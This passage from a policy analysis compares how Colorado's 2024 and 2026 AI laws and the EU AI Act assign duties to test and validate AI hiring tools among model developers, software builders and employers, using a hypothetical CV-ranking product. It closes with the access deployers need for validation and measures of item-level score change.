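The CV-software company would have had to give employers an account of how it had evaluated the product for performance and discrimination before selling it. It would also have had to provide a summary of the training data, the intended uses, the known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, and instructions for monitoring. If its own testing showed that the product had probably discriminated against people, or an employer sent it a credible report of discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers.

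The act did not prescribe an evaluation, so a company could have met the documentation rule by accurately describing a poor test. It still had some reason to run a good one. A company that complied with the developer rules was presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption, and a careless test would have been obvious evidence to cite.

### What deployers had to assess

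The employer had to set up a risk management programme that named the staff and procedures it would use to find and reduce discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable given NIST's framework or a similar standard, the employer's size, and the sensitivity of the data.

It also had to complete an impact assessment when it deployed the product, repeat it at least once a year, and do another within 90 days of a substantial modification becoming available. Each assessment had to cover:

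- the product's purpose, benefits and setting
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the employer had done about it
- the categories of data going in and the outputs coming out
- any data the employer had used to customise the product
- "any metrics used to evaluate the performance and known limitations" of the system
- what the employer told applicants about the product
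- monitoring and human oversight after launch

The word "any" made the rule on metrics much weaker, because an employer had to list the metrics it had used but did not have to use any particular ones. The employer also had to include only what it reasonably knew or could obtain. It could probably have copied the seller's accuracy figures into the form. Such figures can be a poor guide to performance at a particular site, as hospitals found with the first Epic sepsis model.

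The annual review was closer to a real test. At least once a year, the employer or a contractor had to check that the product was not causing discrimination, which is hard to do without comparing results between groups. But the act set no sample size, error measure or pass mark. A review for discrimination also differs from domain validation, because a product that overlooked good applicants at random would have worked poorly without treating any group worse than another.

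Legislators also tried to make testing less risky for companies. Running a system solely to look for discrimination did not count as discrimination, so an employer could safely test the product on old applications. A company that found and fixed a violation through red teaming, internal review or user feedback had a defence, provided it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

The attorney general could demand an employer's assessment, but the state's open records law did not apply to it. Applicants would normally have seen only a general statement on the employer's website and the notices about their own cases.

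### The exemption for small deployers

An employer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent staff could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment, the annual review and the website statement. To qualify, it had to avoid training the product on its own data, keep to the uses the seller had disclosed, and show consumers any broadly equivalent impact assessment the seller had given it. It still owed applicants reasonable care, notices and a chance to appeal, and had to report any discrimination it discovered.

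With this exemption, legislators in effect admitted that many small companies cannot assess an AI system themselves, and let them rely on the seller's assessment instead. That works for a fault in the product, such as a prompt that penalises career breaks, because the fault is the same for every customer. But the seller never sees how one employer's recruiters use the ranking, so its assessment cannot cover faults there. The wording also suggests that if the seller had supplied no assessment, the employer could have claimed the exemption anyway, because it would have had nothing to pass on.

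The condition about training data makes sense, because the seller's assessment is out of date once an employer retrains the product. The staff limit is harder to defend, because the number of staff is a poor guide to how many people a bad product could harm, even if it is a reasonable guide to whether a company employs a statistician. A recruitment agency with 30 staff might rank 20,000 applicants a year, while a factory with 60 workers might rank 200.

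### Who would have tested the hiring product?

Suppose the product gives low rankings to people with career breaks. A career break is not a protected characteristic, so the act would have mattered only if the ranking disadvantaged a protected group, most obviously women.

The CV-software company could have found this problem before sale with the paired CVs described earlier. The act did not name that test, but it would have required the company to tell employers how it had evaluated the product for discrimination. The employer might have found the same problem in its annual review by comparing the rankings of men and women, but with only 60 good applicants to study, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. An employer with 40 staff would not have had to do the annual review.

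The model developer would normally have had no part in this, unless the model itself counted as a high-risk system. The developer might have been the only company able to explain why the model penalized career breaks, but the act gave the CV-software company no clear right to an explanation.

### Why the act never took effect

Companies were supposed to comply from 1 February 2026. When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he told legislators in a letter that he worried about its effect on technology companies. Business groups pressed for changes, and in a special session in August 2025 legislators postponed the act until June 2026.

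Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) gives an example of how hard the act was to apply. In 2024 the legislature's analysts assumed the act would not affect any of the state's existing computer systems. Software companies then added generative AI to many ordinary business products, and the state's technology office had to catalogue them and evaluate their risks. A private employer could have faced the same work without buying anything new.

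In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. On 27 April a federal court ordered Attorney General Phil Weiser not to enforce the act until he had finished making rules and the court had ruled in the case. According to the fiscal note, the order also covers any legislation amending the act.

The replacement resembled a proposal from a state AI policy work group. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* compares that proposal with the 2024 act. A Senate committee heard the bill on 5 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

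### What changed in 2026

The new act applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers most of the fields the old one did, but not legal services. Medical devices under federal oversight are largely exempt, and so are hospitals except when they make employment decisions. A Colorado hospital would therefore have to tell patients in general terms that it uses advanced technology, but the act would not require it to validate a sepsis model.

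| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developer and deployer | None in this act; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Describe how the developer evaluated the system | Yes | No |
| Disclose limitations | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Give instructions for use and monitoring | Yes | Yes, and for human review where applicable |
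| Announce changes | Developer updates a public statement within 90 days of a substantial modification | Developer notifies each deployer of material updates within a reasonable time |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developer and deployer, within 90 days | No |
| Run a risk programme | Deployer | No |
| Complete impact assessments | Deployer | No |
| Review the system each year for discrimination | Deployer | No |
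| Tell people about the system before the decision | Deployer | Deployer; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Respond after an adverse decision | Deployer gives reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Deployer explains the system's role within 30 days, then offers correction and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
| Exempt small deployers | From the programme, assessments, annual review and website statement | No exemption by size |

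The duty to announce updates is an improvement for a deployer that wants to validate a product. Under the 2026 act, the CV-software company must tell the employer about a new version that is likely to affect the rankings materially. Public release notes are enough if the company also tells each customer directly that it has published them. An employer that validated the product in March would know to retest it after a June update, though the act does not require retesting.

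The 2026 law's narrower rule on limitations could discourage testing, because developers must disclose a bias they find but can avoid that duty by not looking for it. The 2024 act partly avoided this problem by also covering limitations that a company could reasonably foresee.

Human review under the new act also serves a different purpose from the checks in the law firm's test described earlier. The reviewer must be trained, consider the main evidence, have authority to change the decision and not simply defer to the product. This could help an applicant whom the product ranked too low. But the review happens only when a rejected applicant asks for it, so the employer would learn little about how often the product ranks applicants too low.

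The new duties apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A small employer that the old act would have exempted from the impact assessment still has to send notices and offer reviews under the new one. Legislators may have seen less need for an exemption once they had removed the assessments.

### When a model developer falls outside the 2026 act

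The act applies only when a tool materially influences a decision. A product that ranks applicants usually does, but one that only summarises CVs for a recruiter to read is exempt.

A general chatbot is also exempt if nobody marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its output in them. The 2024 act had an exemption for chatbots too, but it did not apply if the chatbot was in fact a substantial factor in a decision.

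Suppose a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, against the chatbot's usage policy. The chatbot company would probably have no disclosure duties, because those arise only when someone supplies the tool for this kind of decision. The employer's position is less certain. The Colorado General Assembly wrote that the chatbot must not be intended "by a person" for such use, which could be read to include the recruiter. On that reading, the employer would have to notify applicants and explain adverse decisions, but could not count on any documents from the chatbot company.

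The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed or marketed the component for these decision tools and knew that somebody had built it into one. An earlier developer no longer counts as one when an unrelated company modifies its system in a way that changes the intended use.

A model developer that advertises its model for hiring would be a developer under the act. One that sells general access without asking what its customers are building might have no duties to them, even if hundreds of them make hiring products. As noted earlier, this is the weakness of dividing duties according to what each company knows.

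The attorney general has proposed making developers pass more information down the supply chain. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, has a rule for "midstream developers", which build one covered tool into another. One example is a company that builds an application on other companies' language models. It would have to obtain the act's required documents from upstream developers as far as possible and make them available to its customers.

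That would help when the model developer has to produce documents. But if the developer falls outside the act, the CV-software company may have nothing to obtain.

The August draft also calls for developers to explain how a deployer can monitor the tool, including by analysing aggregate data where appropriate. An employer that followed such instructions could find the career-break problem, but neither the act nor this part of the draft requires employers to do the analysis.

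### How the companies share fault

A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. In such a suit, the 2026 act divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed to the violation. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, and only if the product materially influenced the decision.

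If a court found that the CV product unlawfully disadvantaged women, it might assign 70% of the fault to the CV-software company for hiding a known problem and 30% to the employer for ignoring complaints. The act voids any contract clause that would make the employer pay the software company's share. This limits a large seller's power to shift its legal risk onto a small customer, though both companies can still buy insurance.

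The seller would not be liable under these provisions, however, if the employer used the product to choose whom to lay off and the seller had never intended that use. If the seller had also supplied the documents the act requires, it could still enforce a clause protecting it from the employer's misuse.

The 2026 act creates no new joint liability like that in product liability law. A court dividing fault has to work out what each company did wrong, which may be difficult if none of them kept test records. A careful company therefore has a reason to test and keep the results, but a company that suspects its product is biased has a reason not to, because a bad result would be evidence against it.

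### Did Colorado remove the only required testing?

Critics of the 2024 act can reasonably argue that many of its duties were unworkable. An employer would have had to assess a system whose training data it could not see and whose seller could withhold trade secrets. Because the employer had to report only what it reasonably knew, an assessment with little detail might have satisfied the rule without protecting anyone. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the replacement as shifting attention from the technology to its outcomes.

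The new bill had support well beyond the technology industry. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the Colorado Technology Association, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition and the state's hospital association among the bill's supporters at the Senate hearing. Consumer Reports, the research institute Data & Society, the workers' rights group Towards Justice and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments.

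The best argument against the change is that each notice covers one person's case, while discrimination often shows up only across many people. If a product rejects 30% of qualified men and 45% of qualified women, each rejected woman might receive an accurate explanation of her own case, but none of them could see the difference in rates. The employer and the CV-software company have the data to find that difference, but the new act does not require either to check for it.

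The 2024 act fell short of requiring proper validation. It never specified a test, addressed discrimination rather than accuracy in general, and exempted small deployers from most of the work. But it required larger deployers to check for discrimination every year and keep assessments that the attorney general could inspect. Colorado removed those checks before anyone could find out whether they worked. New York City, by contrast, kept a law requiring bias audits of some automated hiring tools.

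Legislators could have dropped the long assessments and kept a smaller duty, such as requiring the CV-software company to compare rankings across its customers each year. The company would have had more data than any one employer, and small employers would not have needed a statistician.

### The rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules. His department issued a revision of the August draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce's response, gives the main business objections.

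One of them concerns how to tell whether a tool influenced a decision. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume influence if a decision-maker reviewed the tool's output about a person and then reached a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that a recruiter might have reached the same decision independently. The objection is fair, but the draft already lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. An employer could collect this evidence by asking recruiters to record their own judgement before they see the tool's ranking, which would also help it validate the tool.

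Crenshaw also objects to a presumption that deployers know where their suppliers obtained personal data. It seems deployers would be responsible for parts of the value chain they may not be able to see, even without impact assessments. EPIC, a privacy research group, and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the hearing complained about the short time to prepare. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months after the final rules are published. The attorney general's department offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding.

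Enforcement will be modest. The legislature paid for 40% of a lawyer's position for one year to write the rules, and expects the department to handle complaints with its existing staff. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation.

xAI's lawsuit could delay even that. It was still pending on 8 October and enforcement was on hold, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the date for compliance. The court's order restrains enforcement and does not change that date, so companies may owe the new duties for some time before anyone can enforce them. Only the attorney general can do so, and adopting the rules will satisfy just one of the court's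 two conditions.

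## How EU law divides duties along the value chain

The EU AI Act requires more testing than either of Colorado's laws, and most of it falls on the company in the middle of the value chain. In the hiring example, the model developer must document its model and, if the model is powerful enough, test it for severe dangers. The CV-software company must test the product before selling it. The employer must use the product properly and watch for problems, but does not have to measure its accuracy before recruiters rely on it.

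These duties start on different dates. The rules on models already apply, while the rules on hiring products start in December 2027.

### What every model developer owes

Under Article 53, a model developer must give documentation to companies that intend to build on its model. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and help them comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, maximum input and output sizes, and the type and origin of its training data.

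Test results are not on that list. The developer must keep a separate record of how it tested the model and what it found, but it has to share this record only with regulators, and only on request. The main regulator for models is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The CV-software company could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without seeing some results. The developer could reply that the Act protects its trade secrets.

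A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to provide either document, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that builds on a smaller open model may therefore have to learn about it by testing it.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models and can spread along the value chain. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

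This is the closest the Act comes to assigning dangerous-capability evaluation to developers. But its definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on fundamental rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The developer might therefore have to look for the danger of many hiring products sharing one model's bias against applicants with career breaks, which NIST assigned to nobody.

The Act leaves the details of these evaluations to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, set its own risk tiers, test each model against them, add safeguards, and send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear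 weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but has much more freedom over which of them to pursue.

The procedure resembles Anthropic's and has the same weakness, since the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The main difference from California's law is that a regulator receives the evidence and can question it. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

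Signing the Code does not prove that a developer has complied. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance. Developers can still rely on the Code to demonstrate that they comply, but those that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate method. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

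Commitment 8 of the Code also covers how a developer assigns four responsibilities internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the developer must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Act has no comparable rule for testing by deployers.

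### The CV-software company's tests

The Act classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The provider of such a system is usually the company that builds the application, here the CV-software company. The provider's duties appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked.

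Article 9 requires the company to test the product before putting it on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the product's purpose. This resembles the law firm's pass rule in Reynolds's constructed study. The CV-software company would have to set its threshold before running the test. It might require, for example, that the top third of the product's list include at least 95% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would interview.

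The company chooses the metric and the threshold. Article 15 requires the product to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, be robust, and perform consistently throughout its life, but no article sets a numerical threshold for hiring. The technical standards meant to make these requirements more concrete are late.

Article 10 requires test data to be representative enough for the system's intended purpose and to reflect the relevant features of where and how it will be used. A company that tested a hiring tool only on applications for Dutch accounting jobs would struggle to meet this requirement if it sold the tool to Polish hospitals. The article also covers training data, but if a system is developed without training a model, the rules apply only to its test data. A company that only writes a prompt for someone else's model could argue that its system falls into this group. If that argument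 succeeded, the company would have to test for bias against applicants with career breaks, but would not have to examine the data from which the model learned that bias.

The company must declare the product's accuracy, and the metric it used, in the instructions for use. The instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances that could lower the accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups of people. This is more than Colorado's 2026 law requires. As with the first Epic sepsis model, the buyer still has to ask what the accuracy figure measures, which here depends on what the company counted as a good applicant.

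No outsider has to check any of this before sale. According to the Digital Omnibus, the Act currently provides outside assessors for stand-alone systems only if they are biometric, such as those that recognise emotions. The CV-software company assesses its own product, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. It keeps the technical file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. The employer has no general right to see the file.

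These duties do not apply to some hiring tools. A tool that only performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting missing certificates, may not count as high-risk if it does not profile applicants. Its provider must still document its judgement that the tool is not high-risk and register it in an EU database, though the law firm Cooley notes that registration is now simpler.

### What the employer has to do

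The employer's duties are in Article 26. It must:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the product and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- tell applicants, and any affected workers and their representatives, about the system

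The employer must stop using the product and tell the seller and the authorities if it has reason to think the product endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed.

None of these duties amounts to domain validation. An employer could buy the product, train its recruiters and start ranking real applicants without first testing it on past applications.

The employer also monitors the CV software according to the seller's instructions, so the seller largely decides how much checking its customers do. It could tell every employer to run the product on 200 past applications before going live, and the employer would then have a legal duty to take appropriate steps to do so. This would fill the gap with little effort, but a seller that adds work for its customers may lose sales to one that doesn't.

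An employer that discovers unlawful discrimination by the product may also have to report it as a "serious incident", because the term includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. As in Colorado, the employer's duty to report discrimination is clearer than its duty to look for it.

The Digital Omnibus makes it easier for deployers to check for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information, such as data about ethnicity, religion and health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, and the amendment extends this permission to deployers. The use must be strictly necessary, and the deployer must first consider whether other data would work. It must also restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the change does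 not oblige anyone to test for bias.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that used the CV product would have to do this assessment, but a private factory would not.

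The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm and in what way, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer sends the results to the authorities. It may use the provider's information and reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case. Colorado's repealed impact assessment had a place for metrics, but the EU assessment does not require an error rate, so a deployer could complete it without running the product.

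### How a deployer becomes a provider

An employer can take on the CV-software company's duties without intending to. Article 25 lists three ways a deployer, distributor or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

One way a company can become the provider is by putting its own name on the product. A recruitment agency that resold the CV product under its own brand would become the provider, although it could agree by contract that the original company would carry out the provider's duties.

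A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by making a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Suppose the employer retrains the product on ten years of its own hiring decisions. If this made the product less accurate or more biased, the employer would probably have to meet all the provider's requirements for the changed version, including testing it against thresholds set in advance. The original provider could reduce the uncertainty by covering some kinds of retraining in its first assessment and describing them in the instructions.

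The law is still vague about where ordinary adjustment ends and substantial modification begins. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office was working on guidelines about substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain.

A company also becomes a provider if it gives an ordinary AI system a new, high-risk purpose. An employer may do this when its recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. Read literally, the article would then require the employer to have a risk management system, a technical file and tests, even for a five-minute task. Few employers would realise this, and a regulator might hesitate to read the article so strictly.

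The chatbot company may also have duties. In May 2026 the Commission consulted on draft guidelines about which systems are high-risk. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, explains that a system's intended purpose will include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes them. A chatbot company that banned hiring in its terms but showed a recruiter comparing CVs in an advertisement could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system itself. Colorado's 2026 law also covers how a company markets its chatbot, but it deals less directly with a usage policy that the advertising contradicts.

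### What earlier suppliers must hand over

When an employer takes over as provider, the CV-software company stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate. The 2026 amendment specifies that this includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the product fails, and targeted technical access, "including for testing and validation".

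This is one of the few places where the Act gives a company further down the chain a right to access for testing, but only a deployer that has become a provider can use it. An employer that used the CV product unchanged would have no such right under Article 25, even if it wanted to test the product thoroughly.

A supplier can also opt out of helping by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a supplier whose customer ignores the warning, but it leaves the customer with all the provider's duties and no right to the supplier's help with them.

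The provider of a high-risk system, here the CV-software company, must also have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or other component for it, such as the model developer. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to this list by name, which removes a doubt about whether the rule covered model developers.

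This rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of open foundation models. That is in tension with Article 53, which excuses many of the same developers from providing documentation. A developer also probably couldn't sign an agreement with every company that downloads its weights. Standard terms attached to the download might be enough, if regulators accepted them.

The amendment also introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking either rule. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but their use will be voluntary. A small builder can now tell a large developer that the law requires an agreement, which it could not do under NIST's guidance. Whether the agreement will contain enough for proper validation depends on what the developer is willing to offer.

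### When a builder becomes a model developer

Article 25 concerns systems, but a company that further trains another company's foundation model might also become the provider of a new model, with duties under Article 53 and perhaps Article 55. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats these "fine-tuners" as a separate group between model developers and the companies that integrate models into products. The Act has no separate category for them, so the Commission had to decide when they count as model providers.

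Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider when its own training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company does not know that amount and cannot estimate it, fixed limits apply instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of the Act's 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other models, it is a third of 10²³, a figure from the guidelines rather than the Act.

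A typical builder will not come close. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the CV-software company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (50,000 × 1,000 × 3) = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations

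That is about 1/37,000 of the limit for a model with systemic risk. When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few companies to cross the threshold.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes under Article 53, so it isn't responsible for the original training. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the extra duties for such models.

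Computation is easy to measure, and the threshold spares thousands of small companies from duties meant for large developers. But computation is a poor measure of danger, since a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In the example above, the CV-software company would not have to repeat any of the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. It would have to test the hiring product under Article 9, but only for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the intended use or foreseeable misuse. A regulator could argue that these risks include help with weapons, but a company testing a CV product is unlikely to think of that.

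An employer can thus become the provider of a high-risk system by retraining the CV product with very little computation, far less than it would take to become the provider of a model.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July.

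| Date | What starts to apply | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for foundation models (Articles 53 and 55) | Model developer |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties | Model developer |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 | Model developer |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Articles 9, 15, 25, 26 and 27 | CV-software company and employer |
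| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under EU product laws, such as those for medical devices | None; a sepsis tool would be an example |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | A public employer and its supplier |

Parliament and the Council said they delayed the rules mainly because standards and guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. CERRE reports that the Commission had wanted to make the start date depend on when standards were available, but legislators preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, though the standards might still not be ready by then.

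Products already on sale get further relief. If the CV-software company launches its product before 2 December 2027, the new duties will apply only after a significant change to the design. The relief covers a type of product, so the company could keep selling the same version to new customers for years.

This gives a company a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible. For products built on foundation models, the advantage may not last, since developers regularly retire old models. Replacing the model inside the product looks like a significant change to its design, but the Act does not settle the question.

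### What the delay means for the division

The AI Act has required model developers to look for systemic risks since August 2025. Its requirements for the CV-software company to test its product and for the employer to supervise it start 28 months later, in December 2027. Until then, discrimination and data protection law still apply to the company and the employer, but neither body of law sets out a test like the one in Article 9.

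The CV-software company can already ask for the documentation under Article 53, but because of the delay it cannot yet rely on Article 25 to demand a written agreement or technical access. It would be wise to ask for both now, since collecting test data and negotiating with its suppliers may take more than a year.

There is a reasonable case for starting with developers, because they are few and well funded and their releases reach every user at once. But people such as job applicants must wait longer for their main protection under the Act, which is in the postponed part.

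Supervision will be divided the same way once all the rules apply. The AI Office will supervise the model developer, and national authorities will supervise the CV-software company and the employer. According to Orrick, however, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. If the developer sold its own CV product, the AI Office could compare the model's tests with the product's. In the more common case, where separate companies make the model and the product, national and EU officials would have to combine their evidence to trace a fault from the ranking back to the model.

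### Liability for defective software

The AI Act contains little about compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes companies pay for harm from defective products, and it expressly includes software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to govern older products.

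Injured people may not have the same rights in every country after that date. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, but an injured person generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants will have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Suppose an EU hospital buys a sepsis tool built on a foundation model, and the tool fails to detect a patient's sepsis. The patient then suffers organ damage. To claim against the company that made the tool, the patient must show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the company was careless. If the fault lay in the model, the patient can also claim against the model developer as the maker of a defective component. As under the US rule that Wang and colleagues describe,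 each company is liable for the full amount, and they settle between themselves who finally pays.

A hospital that uses the tool unchanged is not liable under the directive, although it may be under national negligence law. If it substantially modifies the tool, it can become liable as a manufacturer, unless it proves that the harm came from a part it did not change. This is more lenient than Article 25, which makes the modifier responsible for the duties for the whole system.

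The directive also gives companies reasons to test and keep records. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though some countries may not allow this defence. Because the defence depends on what was discoverable, a company gains nothing by having failed to look. A company also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

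Courts must also presume a defect if a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been delayed, a claimant cannot yet invoke this presumption by showing that a builder skipped the tests in Article 9, though a breach of the existing medical device rules could still trigger it.

The directive does little for the rejected job applicant because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination and lost income from a missed job are not by themselves grounds for a claim. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. An applicant whom the CV product wrongly ranked last would have to sue under national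 discrimination law. The defendant would probably be the employer, which has the least duty to test of any company in the chain.

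## Do deployers get the access that validation needs?

Deployers can usually get a working product and some account of what has changed. They have more difficulty getting a version that stays the same, detailed test results, or clear permission to publish their findings. The law fills few of these gaps. Colorado's 2026 act makes sellers announce material updates, and the EU AI Act will give only companies that count as providers a right to technical access for testing. Ordinary deployers therefore depend mostly on what their suppliers choose to offer.

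### Six things to ask for

In the hiring example, the employer wants to test the CV product on old applications and then keep using the version it tested. It needs six things:

| What the employer needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A fixed version of the model and the product | The results describe a product that no longer exists |
| Notice of changes | The employer does not know when to test again |
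| Configuration details, such as the model build, prompt and settings | It cannot tell whether two tests covered the same product, or where a fault began |
| Test results for individual items | It cannot see whether the failures fall on cases like its own |
| Logs of inputs, outputs and human decisions | It cannot reconstruct a bad ranking or measure what its recruiters caught |
| Permission to test and to publish | It may breach its contract, and other buyers learn nothing from its work |

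The employer can keep some of the logs itself. It has to get the rest from the CV-software company, which can pass on only what the model developer gives it. If the developer retires a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the CV-software company cannot keep the old version running, even if its customers want it.

### What an average can hide

Item-level results are the least familiar entry on the list, and a seller might reasonably ask why an overall score is not enough. Reynolds answers with a constructed example. Suppose a developer scores a model on N questions, changes something, and scores it again. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and δᵢ is the change on question i. The net change is the average of these changes:

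L = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N) / N

A gain of 0.2 on one question cancels a loss of 0.2 on another, so L can be zero when every score has moved. A second measure, item instability, ignores the direction of each change:

INS = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

A third, worst-tail degradation, is the average fall among the questions that got worst, here the worst tenth. Reynolds applies these measures to three imaginary sets of 100 questions:

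| Constructed case | Net change | Item instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no score moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 50 scores rise by 0.2 and 50 fall by 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C: no score moves, but ten questions have an expected loss of 0.8 both before and after | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that published only the net change would report zero for all three cases. In case B, the 50 questions that got worse might all concern foreign qualifications. An employer that recruits abroad would then have a worse product with an unchanged score. In case C, even a full list of changes would look reassuring, because it would omit the ten serious failures that already existed. The employer therefore needs the scores themselves as well as the differences between them.

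Case B resembles a real result in the dataset mentioned earlier, where irrelevant text barely changed average scores but changed scores on individual questions much more. The dataset's 32 comparisons share questions and use related models, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

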